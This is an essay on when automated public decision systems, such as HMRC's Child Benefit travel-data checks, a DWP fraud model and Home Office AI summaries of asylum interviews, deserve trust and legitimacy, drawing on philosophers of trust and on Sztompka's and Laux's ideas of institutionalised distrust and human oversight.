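# Trust in automated public decision systems: reasons to trust and the ability to distrust

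## Automated public decisions and the meaning of trust, distrust and legitimacy

An automated public decision system is software that makes or significantly influences a public body's decisions about individuals, together with the staff and procedures around it. Tax authorities use such systems to select benefit claims for investigation, police forces use them to estimate who will reoffend, and immigration ministries use them to summarize interviews before an official rules on an asylum claim. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about when the public ought to accept these systems' decisions. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what it means to trust or distrust a public body and what gives that body the right to decide.

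Maeve Kerr, an invented claimant, is a school secretary in Newry, Northern Ireland, with two children. She flies from Belfast to Spain for a week, flies back to Dublin because the ticket is cheaper, and takes a bus home across the land border. More than a year later, the tax authority stops her Child Benefit and sends her a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. A computer had compared a list of claimants with airline records and flagged her because it found a flight out of the United Kingdom but no flight back in. Nobody checked the wage reports that her employer sends to the same tax authority every month.

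Maeve relied on the benefit payment until the letter came. To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that they will perform as expected, and she had timed the childminder's standing order to the day the payment arrived. We can also ask whether she trusted the tax authority, whether she distrusts it now, whether it deserved her trust, and whether it had the right to stop her money. In everyday speech, people treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

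### Three kinds of system

Maeve's story is based on a real programme. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million British families, wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the Home Office searched its travel data for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. This is a fixed rule, meaning that a person writes down a condition and software applies it to everybody alike. HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and left the claimant to prove residence. It opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. The auditors estimated that 38% of the cases were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% were eligible or were dropped once HMRC looked at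 payroll records.

Airline data record an intention to travel, so people who never left the country came under suspicion. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of illness and who received a letter about it two years later. HMRC had known of this weakness. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs of a job in Britain and removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved that check to the end of the process because HMRC expected to use temporary workers who could not carry it out. The rule stayed simple but the procedure around it got worse, which is a good reason to count staff and procedures as part of the system. HMRC has since restored the early check, and from March 2026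 it has given claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

By contrast, nobody writes the rule behind a learned score. A program searches past cases for patterns that went with a certain outcome, then uses them to rate new cases. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with people who ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. According to the December 2025 public record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the software estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests with a high estimate go to an employee, who decides. That employee sees no score, isn't told which cases the model sent, and receives a sample of other requests for comparison. DWP says the model is about three times as effective as the comparison sample at finding risky requests. The absolute numbers are small.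 DWP told MPs that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had picked out, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It withholds the model's design, its training data and the scale of its use, so outsiders can find out what kind of model it is but not what would raise a claimant's score.

Since April 2026 asylum caseworkers at the Home Office have had a tool that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to write short summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less on each transcript, a reduction of 32%, with no visible change in the quality of decisions. The trial was small, and specialists read every summary before a caseworker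 saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

That filter was not kept in daily use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked, or 22%, failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is hard to say how bad a summary must be to fail.

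Such a tool does not decide claims, but it plausibly shapes decisions, which is enough to make it part of an automated public decision system. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer headed *Asylum* (2026) that the tool cannot decide claims, and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they rule. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that no rule obliges caseworkers to check a summary against the transcript, and that a summary shapes what they notice. The pilot partly supports this reply, since the 23 minutes came out of the time caseworkers spent on transcripts.

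Other language models are used only for sorting. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes one that goes through about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, for instance when a letter mentions suicide. The model may well affect who gets a call, but it doesn't affect what anyone is paid.

The advances model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "high risk of fraud" and "not". Its *features* are the facts it uses about each case; DWP says only that they come from the characteristics of the claim. *Labels* are the answers attached to past cases, from which the program learns, and in this model they are the outcomes of earlier advances. A label records what officials found, so an undetected fraud can enter the data as an honest claim. The program gives each case a *score*, and cases that score above a *threshold*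 go to staff. An honest claimant above the threshold is a *false positive*, and a fraudster below it is a *false negative*. Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests are fraudulent. A high threshold might flag 50 requests and catch 20 of the frauds, which leaves 30 false positives and 20 false negatives. A lower one might flag 200 and catch 35, so that only 5 frauds get through but 165 honest people face an enquiry. Whoever sets the threshold can use statistics to describe this trade-off, but must still decide how many honest people it is acceptable to delay.

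The same terms fit the Child Benefit rule, whose threshold was 12 weeks. Maeve is a false positive. A claimant who had emigrated by ferry would have been a false negative, because at that stage the match used only flights. The terms also help prevent a common confusion between shares of different groups. The same 14,000 or so households are 59% of those under investigation but about one in 500 of all families on Child Benefit. Both figures are correct, and critics and ministers will tend to quote different ones. The terms work less well for the asylum summaries. A summary that leaves out an arrest has no score and crosses no threshold, and the error is hard to find without reading the whole transcript.

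### Reliance, trust and distrust

People often rely on things they do not trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been keeping time for them. Similarly, after someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have to go on buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. In her view, trust also involves depending on the other party's good will. We can tell trust from mere reliance by asking whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment.

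Baier's wording was milder than the version that became standard. She wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a later paper on her influence, criticizes most of the literature for dropping the second half. The milder phrase suits public administration. A parent who loses three weeks' benefit through a clerical shortcut may find "betrayal" too strong a word and still have a kind of grievance that a late bus does not cause.

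The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that only things with wills can have good will, but she counts firms and government bodies among them. Good will is still an awkward thing to look for in a tax authority, and Katherine Hawley's account of trust, from a 2014 paper, leaves out motives altogether. On her account, as described in Jason D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020), to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Distrusting them also involves believing that they have the commitment, but not relying on them to meet it.

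Hawley's examples show how commitment distinguishes trust and distrust from mere reliance and non-reliance. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so you plan to eat the leftovers. If one day she finishes it all herself, you go hungry, but she owes you no apology. Hawley also does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but they never undertook to do so, and it would therefore be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them on this. The distinction explains why someone who has wrongly distrusted another person ought to feel remorse, while someone who has merely failed to foresee a gift need not.

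A role can create a commitment in this sense without any promise. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who has no commitment to supply opioids. Suggesting another treatment does not give the patient reason for distrust, but neglecting the patient's health would. HMRC's role commits it to pay parents who qualify. If Maeve gets her money back but starts saving some each month in case HMRC stops it again, she distrusts HMRC by Hawley's definition, because she still believes it has a commitment to pay her but no longer relies on it to do so.

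Hawley herself doubted whether any of this applies to groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not hold for them, as Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups*. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can trust software, as opposed to relying on it, but an automated public decision system also includes officials, who have commitments. For public bodies it is natural to combine the two accounts and say that trust is reliance plus the view that the trusted party is answerable for a commitment, so that its failure counts as a betrayal and not only a malfunction.

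Jonathan Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, found a gap in Hawley's definition. Hilary knows that an online shop promises delivery by Christmas, and knows from experience that it keeps the promise. She still buys the present from a local shop, because it costs less there and she likes to support local business. By Hawley's definition she distrusts the online shop, because she believes in its commitment and does not rely on it, but she plainly does not distrust it. In a real parallel, some higher earners choose not to claim Child Benefit because a tax charge would take the money back, and that choice implies no suspicion of HMRC. Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires a person to hold back *because of* doubts about whether the other party can be relied on. Trust, in turn, can consist in the belief that the other party would prove reliable if called upon.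 Kelsall later went further and argued that trust needs no reliance at all. In one of his cases, a regulator must inspect three organisations equally strictly although it doubts only one of them. On his view, it trusts the other two even though it inspects them.

In studying public software, it is harder to say whether doubts about competence count as distrust. D'Cruz imagines a nephew, newly qualified in law, who begs to represent you in a difficult case. You decline, though you never doubt his commitment. D'Cruz thinks this can be distrust if the nephew is ignoring a professional duty to know the limits of his own expertise. The HMRC case is similar. No one has suggested that HMRC stopped wanting to pay eligible parents, but the auditors complained that it went ahead with inexperienced staff and a weaker check without working out what that would do to claimants. If distrust is the judgement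 that a party will not honour a commitment it has, it may rest on doubts about skill as much as on doubts about motive.

Most philosophers of trust hold that trust and distrust are contraries rather than contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictory statements is true, as with "the payment arrived" and "the payment did not arrive". Two contrary statements cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold". So a person cannot both trust and distrust HMRC over the same matter, but may well do neither. D'Cruz says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, because he has no evidence either way. A neighbour of Maeve's who has never heard of the travel data is in the same position.

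Paul Faulkner disagrees. He argues that when trust is a general background attitude towards someone, rather than a bet on one particular task, losing it leaves distrust, with no neutral position in between. D'Cruz answers that this describes people who used to trust, not those who never formed a view. He adds that even lost trust can end in agnosticism. You might learn that a person with a good record had never had any option but to be reliable, and conclude that you don't know what they are like. His answer seems right, and it matters for reading polls. If 40% of people say they trust an agency, the other 60% don't necessarily distrust it, and many of them may never have thought about it.

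### Trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the quality of deserving it, which a person or body can have even if nobody trusts them. In the Child Benefit programme, trustworthiness fell before trust did. HMRC's procedure became less trustworthy when staff moved the payroll check in May 2025 and the rollout began that August, but hardly anyone outside HMRC could have known. Public confidence fell later, as calls from parents increased during October and newspapers reported the story, while HMRC was repairing the process in October and November. (The National Audit Office reports a negative impact on public trust, citing press coverage and questions in Parliament but no survey.) For some weeks, then, people trusted a process that did not deserve it, and some may go on distrusting the improved one.

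Legitimacy also has two senses. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a body has the right to decide and should be obeyed, which researchers can measure by asking them. *Justified legitimacy* is the body's actually having that right, whatever people believe. Surveys can't establish this; it takes an argument about such things as law, fairness and whether anyone can hold the body to account. HMRC told the auditors that Child Benefit law gives it discretion to act where someone's eligibility appears to be in question. Maeve might accept that and think HMRC is within its rights, even though she is furious about the form. Her acceptance would be evidence of perceived legitimacy, but it wouldn't settle whether a public body may stop a family's income without warning because of an airline booking.

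The asylum tool shows how widely perceived and justified legitimacy can differ. Illingworth notes that claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that software wrote one. People cannot think less of a decision because of a step they have never heard of, so perceived legitimacy may hold up well as long as nobody finds out. On one account, justified legitimacy requires both good reasons to trust a system and a real ability to distrust it, so it would depend on what the claimant could do about a mistake. Maeve could ring HMRC and send in her payslips, but an asylum seeker whose summary omits an arrest has no way to know that there is anything to correct.

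## The argument that legitimacy needs both reasons to trust and the ability to distrust

The idea that legitimacy needs both reasons to trust and the ability to distrust comes from three researchers at the University of Bristol. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) start with what people expect of a human official, such as a custody officer. People expect the officer to treat suspects alike, keep to the law and respect their rights, and they expect somebody to be able to investigate if a suspect says the officer did none of this. The researchers ask whether these expectations can survive when software makes or shapes the decision. Most of their chapter concerns a tool that police in Durham used to predict reoffending. The argument about legitimacy takes up only about a page, but it is meant to cover welfare, child protection and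 other decisions in which a public body judges an individual.

### The steps of the argument

The paper calls the standards that a decision must meet *normative principles*, and groups them under justice, lawfulness and the protection of rights. *Normative obligations* apply to the system around the decision, which must be transparent and accountable so that outsiders can find out whether the decider followed the principles. When HMRC stopped Maeve's money without looking at her payroll record, she could complain that it had breached a principle by treating her unfairly. If it had also refused to tell her about the missing flight, it would have failed in its obligation to be transparent. Meeting the principles does not guarantee meeting the obligations, or the reverse, since a scrupulous official may keep no records and a ministry may publish every detail of an unjust rule.

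Many decisions never get an individual review. No tribunal could examine more than a small fraction of the advances that DWP pays in a year. For the rest, the public has to rely on deciders "internalising" the principles and applying them when nobody is checking.

Such reliance is rational only if people have grounds for it. With a human official, the grounds might be training and a record of fair dealing. Grounds are harder to find for a classifier, because its rule comes from correlations in past cases and is often hard to interpret. High accuracy is one ground, but under this argument people also need evidence of how the system reached its decision, and evidence that it met a fairness standard fixed beforehand, used no forbidden information and ran under the conditions it was designed for. For example, the error rates of a home pregnancy test tried out on teenagers may not hold when middle-aged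 women use it.

People can have good reasons to trust an office and still be let down by it. The paper covers this step only briefly, but the philosopher O'Neill (2002) argues for it at length in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. She says we need trust because no guarantee is ever complete, so we will sometimes trust people who let us down. Auditors can check the accounts, but then somebody has to trust the auditors. A public with excellent reasons to trust will therefore sometimes trust an office that is failing it, and will need ways to find out. The obligations are supposed to provide them.

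Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that a system's legitimacy depends on both a rational basis for trust and a meaningful ability to exercise distrust. They write that a system that leaves the public seriously short of either is "likely to be perceived as illegitimate, and probably dysfunctional".

### How the same principles serve trust and criticism

The chapter first links principles to trust and obligations to distrust, but by the end it says that principles and obligations together support both, which is more plausible. For example, under the principle of equal treatment, evidence that a fraud model wrongly flags men and women at the same rate is a reason to accept its results. If somebody then discovers that it wrongly flags women twice as often, the complaint will appeal to the same principle. Without such a standard, a claimant could only say that she disliked the outcome.

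Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, gives a reason why trust and criticism should share a basis. Festenstein argues that trusting officials depends on expecting them to keep their commitments, not on thinking they care about our interests, as many theorists hold. For example, you can trust a tennis opponent to play by the rules even if she would love to humiliate you. As on Hawley's account, trust and distrust are opposite judgments about whether she will keep her commitment to the rules. Festenstein adds that because an official's commitments are public, people with no personal stake in a case can also judge whether the official has broken one.

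Obligations can also give people reasons to trust. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the point that having to give reasons disciplines officials, as well as making review possible. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka based a theory of democratic trust on a similar idea.

The paper's assumption that the principles are "commonly understood" is open to question. Festenstein stresses that people argue about what a role commits its holder to, and the paper itself reports that statisticians have several measures of fairness which no classifier can satisfy all at once. Festenstein also notes that we may distrust police officers who do exactly what their role demands, because we think the role itself is defective. Similarly, we may distrust software that applies its rule perfectly, because we think the rule is defective. Maeve could prove that she lives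 in Newry and get her money back without changing the rule that treats a missing return flight as a sign of emigration, so a full ability to distrust would have to include a way to challenge the rule too.

### Distrust as an attitude and as a capability

The ability to distrust that Scantamburlo and colleagues ask for is the practical power to question a decision and get it changed. It differs from distrust in Hawley's sense, which is an attitude people can hold without permission. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* offers a usable test of whether a person has this power. She must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in terms the public body has openly declared.

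Being suspicious of a decision is different from being able to check or challenge it. An asylum seeker may suspect that the Home Office relied on a careless summary but have no way to see it. A parent may have complete faith in HMRC and still be able to get its decision reviewed. So the argument does not require the public to be suspicious, and a poll that finds high trust does not measure whether people could challenge a decision if they wanted to.

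O'Neill is also cautious about polls because people tell pollsters that they don't trust hospital consultants, but are then cross when their operations are delayed. She thinks behaviour is usually better evidence of trust than words, but not where people have no choice, and few people can choose another tax authority.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that people may have formal rights to contest a decision but no ability to exercise them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) names two common causes, a lack of resources and automation bias, which is the tendency of human reviewers to defer to a machine. If the reviewer simply looks at the same score and agrees with it, the claimant's case has not been independently reviewed.

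### The four combinations

A system can give people reasons to trust it, the ability to distrust it, both, or neither. The Child Benefit checks have been in two of these four positions within a year.

In autumn 2025, HMRC's checks gave parents the ability to distrust without good reasons to trust. Parents could answer HMRC's letter and send evidence, but the checks were wrong about most of the people investigated, so nobody had good reason to trust the results. Challenging the checks was also a burden, because parents had to do it after their payments had stopped.

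Since March 2026 the same programme has come closer to offering both reasons to trust it and the ability to distrust it. The restored payroll check is a reason to take the remaining suspicions more seriously, and claimants can now reply before they lose any money. This judgement is based on the procedure's design, and a low rate of false positives in practice would be a better reason to trust it.

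DWP's model for Universal Credit advances offers reasons to trust without much ability to distrust. The comparison with a sample of other requests and the rule that hides the score from the employee who decides are real reasons to trust it. But because of that rule, the employee could not tell a claimant whether the model had picked her out. Even if she gets a refusal reconsidered, she cannot question her selection. Both reasons also come from DWP itself, and outsiders cannot check them.

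A public register can leave people in a similar position with even less information. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, warns that such disclosure may shift the work of accountability onto the public without providing the visibility or institutions needed to do it. The study argues that if scrutiny ends with the register instead of starting there, the register may appear to steady trust while eroding it over time. Being listed does not, by itself, seem to be a reason to trust a system.

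For many years BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills in Spain, offered neither reasons to trust it nor the ability to distrust it. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, had built a web calculator for the same discount, and some users reported that the calculator found them eligible although the government had turned them down. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio complains that applicants lacked information about why they had failed. It also reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blames a complicated application process as well as faulty software, so the shortfall does not measure the program's errors.

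The government refused to release the code, and Spain's National Court backed it in 2024. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the court relied on a government report which claimed that attackers could use the code to mine cryptocurrency and even access tax data. The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered the code's release in September 2025. It held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy, as Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) explains. A lawsuit is itself a way to exercise distrust, so BOSCO was arguably never a pure example of "neither", but a judgment seven years later was of little use to an applicant who had needed help with that winter's bill.

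### How challenges produce evidence

A successful challenge corrects one decision and can also reveal how the system works. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. If one in ten of the people it wronged complains and wins, the office corrects 50 decisions and leaves 450 wrong. If it then notices that most of the 50 people had flown home through Dublin, it can search for everyone else who did the same, and outsiders who learn of the pattern have a reason to withhold trust until the office does this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, which would make such discoveries routine.

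Challenges can also support trust. If capable people look hard for faults in a system and find few, the rest of us have better grounds for relying on it than its owner's assurances could give us. O'Neill writes that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance". She applies the idea to auditors in a later Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, where she says that a good audit can reveal either trustworthiness or its absence, and so give people reasons to grant or refuse trust. On the reading in Bruno's *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham similarly wanted citizens to distrust public authorities in general and to trust only those officials and institutions that proved worthy of it.

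An absence of complaints may mean that a system makes few mistakes, or that people don't know it exists, as with the asylum summaries. A high success rate on appeal doesn't reveal the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Estimating that rate requires checking a random sample of decisions.

Checks can also damage the work they are meant to examine. O'Neill complained in 2002 that British police had to prepare cases so elaborately that fewer criminals came to court, and that schools had an incentive to choose easier exams to improve their rankings. She wanted public servants to account for their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it, instead of facing ever more targets. Her examples are a good warning against assuming that every new reporting duty makes people better able to distrust. She also suggests that the growing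 number of these duties may have harmed trust, because reports of mistrust grew in the same years. This argument is weaker, since she doubts that people really trusted less and thinks they may only have said so.

### Whether both conditions are necessary

Strictly read, the argument ends with a testable prediction about how people are likely to perceive a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* turns part of this prediction into the hypothesis that people will support AI systems less if they think nobody can contest them. But even if the prediction is true, it concerns perceived legitimacy and does not show that a system lacking one condition has no right to decide. Scantamburlo and colleagues also say that legitimacy itself "rests" on both conditions, which can be read as a claim about justified legitimacy, but they offer little argument for it beyond the steps above.

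One way to supply the missing argument is to ask what goes wrong when either condition is absent. Engin and colleagues defend a related pair, ability and legitimacy, this way. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". Their method applies here, but their result doesn't carry over directly, because by ability they mean mainly the power of governing institutions to understand, inspect and control digital systems.

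Without the ability to distrust, someone wronged by a generally excellent system can't get the mistake put right, and she can't move to a competitor as she might with a careless insurer. The system's good treatment of most people doesn't justify this to her. If people can distrust the system but have no reasons to trust it, they have to rely on complaints to correct its errors. In the example of the 500 wrong decisions, more than four in five of the people affected would have to complain and win for complaints alone to leave fewer than 100 errors standing. A public body that depends on this makes the people it decides about responsible for getting its decisions right, and those who are too ill, busy or frightened to complain will bear the remaining errors.

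This argument seems right to me, as it may to anyone who accepts its premises that officials and programs make mistakes and that reviewers cannot look at everything.

The argument needs both premises. If an independent reviewer thoroughly checked every decision, the public would need reasons to trust the reviewer but not the original decider. If somebody could prove that a program never erred, nobody would need to challenge its results, though people might still object to the rule it applied. No public body described so far is near either extreme. The argument also doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough, only that neither should be "significantly attenuated".

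They concede that their brief discussion "cannot begin to do justice" to the social science literature on trust, and their wording reflects this. They shift from reliance to trust within a sentence, and they worry that algorithms may not "internalise" principles, although a classifier cannot adopt a principle as its own. A small repair would be to attribute the commitment to fairness to the public body, and to treat evidence about the software as evidence of whether that body is keeping its commitment.

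### Who needs the ability to distrust

Scantamburlo and colleagues write about the ability of "the public", which could mean each person or the courts, journalists and auditors who act on everyone's behalf. Only the individual can do some of the checking. Maeve knows that she came home through Dublin, but an auditor sampling HMRC's files would be unlikely to have learnt this in time for her to pay the childminder.

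Other faults are invisible to her. She could not have known that HMRC had moved its payroll check, but the national auditors found out. In Spain, Eva Belmonte and her team at Civio spent seven years on the BOSCO case, according to Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap*, and hardly anyone would do that to get a discount on their electricity bill. The code would not have been much use to most applicants either. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that non-experts usually cannot understand source code, and even experts may be unable to predict from it how a program will behave.

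Specialists' successes can also help people who never complained. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing to cite the BOSCO judgment in requests about algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Spain's National Police have stopped using VeriPol, a program for detecting false crime reports, which can benefit someone reporting a stolen phone even if they have never heard of the program. According to Civio, the interior ministry explained that VeriPol is not valid in court proceedings.

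However, specialists need the technical capacity to judge what is disclosed to them. Engin and colleagues recall the Basel II banking rules, which required international banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators received the disclosures but couldn't judge whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. Even capable auditors mostly look for patterns and rarely get one family's money back. A legitimate system therefore needs both a way for individuals to correct their own cases and an independent body that can examine the whole system. That body can use complaints to decide where to look, but somebody has to collect and compare them, or each one helps only the person who made it.

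## Institutionalised distrust as a source of trust

Courts, audit offices and fixed terms of office existed long before computers, and they all rest on the assumption that people in power may fail or abuse their power. Political theorists call such arrangements *institutionalised distrust*. A constitution sets the date of the next election before anybody knows who will be in office, so holding the election doesn't imply that the people in office have done anything wrong. Citizens can therefore live under a rule based on distrust without feeling suspicious themselves.

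Institutionalised distrust is different from distrust among the public. *Rethinking political distrust* distinguishes the classical "liberal distrust", which theorists consider good for democracy, from citizens' actual distrust of their governments, which the article treats as a threat to democracy. The public may be trusting in a country with strong courts and suspicious in one where courts are weak.

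### Sztompka's two paradoxes

Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argues that how much people trust depends on three things: their estimate of how trustworthy others are, whether they grew up trusting, and whether the culture around them encourages trust. Governments have little influence over upbringing, but they can shape the culture by building good institutions. A culture of trust grows more easily where rules are clear and stable, outsiders can see what officials do, and officials have to answer for it. The first paradox is that democracy breeds trust by institutionalising distrust, since it creates these conditions partly through institutions whose designers expected officials to misbehave.

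The second paradox is that these institutions support trust most when people seldom use them. Sztompka thinks they should remain a "potential insurance of trustworthiness", which people call on only after a significant breach.

Insurance reduces how much people lose when a payment they rely on fails to arrive. Suppose Maeve's childminder takes £20 off the monthly bill of parents who pay by standing order. If the Child Benefit fails to arrive, the standing order bounces, and bank charges and a missed day's work cost Maeve £180. The standing order is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 90%, because at 90% the expected gain (0.9 × £20) equals the expected loss (0.1 × £180). Now suppose that parents can quickly recover £160 of that loss when HMRC stops their money by mistake. Maeve then stands to lose only £20, so the standing order is worthwhile at any chance above 50%. She needs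 less confidence in HMRC to rely on the payment, even though it is no more likely to arrive.

Deterrence makes the payment more likely to arrive. A manager thinking of dropping a payroll check to save staff time has to consider that an auditor may find out and MPs may ask about it. If the threat is credible, it rarely has to be carried out. Some failures will still happen, and the same institutions then help to correct them by getting a family its money back or pressing the office to fix its procedure.

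A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it has much to do with trust. In Baier's example, people who had stopped trusting their fellow shoppers could still rely on those shoppers' fear of the security guards. O'Neill writes that where we have guarantees we don't need to trust. The objection is sound for insurance, which makes it safer to deal with a careless office but doesn't make the office careful. It is weaker for deterrence and correction, because they change how the office behaves. If HMRC pays eligible families year after year, under auditors who would expose it if it didn't, parents have evidence that it keeps its commitments, and their reliance on it may become trust.

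The criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) worries that the more trust there is, the more of it people can betray. Yet distrust damages friendships and workplaces. He would therefore build distrust into institutions, so that people can trust each other in daily life. His example is the jury. If a single citizen decided each case, everyone involved would have to wonder whether that citizen took bribes. With twelve jurors, "through numbers we institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible", and nobody has to accuse a particular juror. There is some evidence that serving on a jury raises people's confidence in judges, though jurors also spend days watching a judge at work, which may explain the effect better than the size of the jury.

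In these examples the distrust is directed at people who hold power, if only for the length of a trial, whereas the Child Benefit match directed it at claimants. Sztompka's argument gives no reason to think that a government will earn trust by building suspicion of its citizens into software. If anything, it supports a second set of checks, on whoever runs the match.

### Whether democracies do breed trust

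The historical record fits poorly with the first paradox. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka reports that trust in rulers and their institutions has decayed while democracy has spread across the world, which he finds strange. If institutionalised distrust reliably bred trust, trust should have grown as democracy spread.

Marta Kołczyńska's *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* describes her research with Paul-Christian Bürkner, which found a positive link between political trust and democracy only in countries that were already strong liberal democracies. In Poland after 2015 and Hungary after 2010, democratic standards fell while overall political trust rose, mainly among supporters of the ruling parties. Kołczyńska argues that high trust can make it easier for such governments to weaken the institutions that restrain them.

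This research doesn't refute Sztompka, because it is mostly about how trust affects democracy, and his claim is about the reverse. But Poland and Hungary show that trust can rise while a government is dismantling institutionalised distrust. It is therefore safer to read the paradox as a claim about well-placed trust. Courts and audits may or may not make people more trusting, but they make it more likely that the bodies people trust deserve that trust.

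### Distrusting the overseers

The legal scholar Johann Laux applies Sztompka's theory to human oversight, in which people are assigned to monitor, correct or stop an automated system. The EU's AI Act requires this check for high-risk systems. Laux points out that overseers are as fallible as other officials, and concludes that institutions should build in distrust of overseers too.

He distinguishes a *first-degree* overseer, who can change what the system's initial output will be, from a *second-degree* overseer, who can only correct it afterwards. By this distinction, HMRC made quite a drastic change when it moved its payroll check to the end of the process. The same search of the same records went from first-degree to second-degree oversight, and HMRC now used it to repair harm that it could have prevented.

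People who design a system can also have first-degree influence. Whoever decided that 12 weeks abroad was suspicious affected every later case without looking at any of them. Laux would give developers some of the duty of oversight, case by case, especially when a system keeps changing after its release and its users cannot oversee it effectively alone.

Overseers can fail because they lack competence or because they have bad incentives. A caseworker may defer to the computer (automation bias) or, as experts sometimes do, trust their own judgement too much and ignore a better prediction. An auditor needs different skills, such as enough statistics to notice that matching errors are more common in border towns. As for incentives, caseworkers may be bored or short of time, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client.

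### Six principles applied to Child Benefit

Sztompka lists twelve democratic principles that institutionalise distrust, from regular elections to the right to sue. Laux condenses them into six for human oversight. Because these principles come from democratic theory rather than a trial, it helps to work out what each would require of one system, the Child Benefit checks.

Under the principle of *justification*, HMRC would have to show that its staff catch the computer's mistakes before relying on them to do it. It could give caseworkers 500 old cases with known answers, then count how many resident families they cleared and how many emigrants they missed. The 2024 pilot provided some evidence of this kind, but only about experienced staff, so it did not show how temporary workers would perform. Laux warns that such tests work well where people agree on what a good result is, as with deaths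 and injuries, but can give an illusion of certainty about values. HMRC can find out whether a family lives in Newry, but it cannot determine by experiment how many weeks an honest family may fairly be left waiting.

*Periodical mandates* would limit how long any outside auditor of the match could serve, so that none of them had a reappointment to protect. Each change of auditor would also lose experience, because the new auditor would have to learn things the previous one knew, such as that people in Newry fly home through Dublin.

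HMRC could apply the principle of *collective decisions* by requiring two caseworkers to agree before it stopped a payment. Suppose each judges 80% of cases correctly, whether or not the family has emigrated, and they make their mistakes independently. One caseworker would wrongly stop payments to 20% of eligible families. Two who had to agree would do so for only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but they would keep paying 36% of the families that had emigrated instead of 20%, because either caseworker could block the decision to stop. If half the families had emigrated, the pair would be right in 80% of cases, the same as one caseworker alone. A majority vote among three would be right in about 90%.

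The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux says that a second person may guard against a corrupt or careless colleague, but that there should be a third if the aim is better judgement. The arithmetic supports this view, but three caseworkers will not correct a mistake they all share, such as believing that a missing return flight proves emigration.

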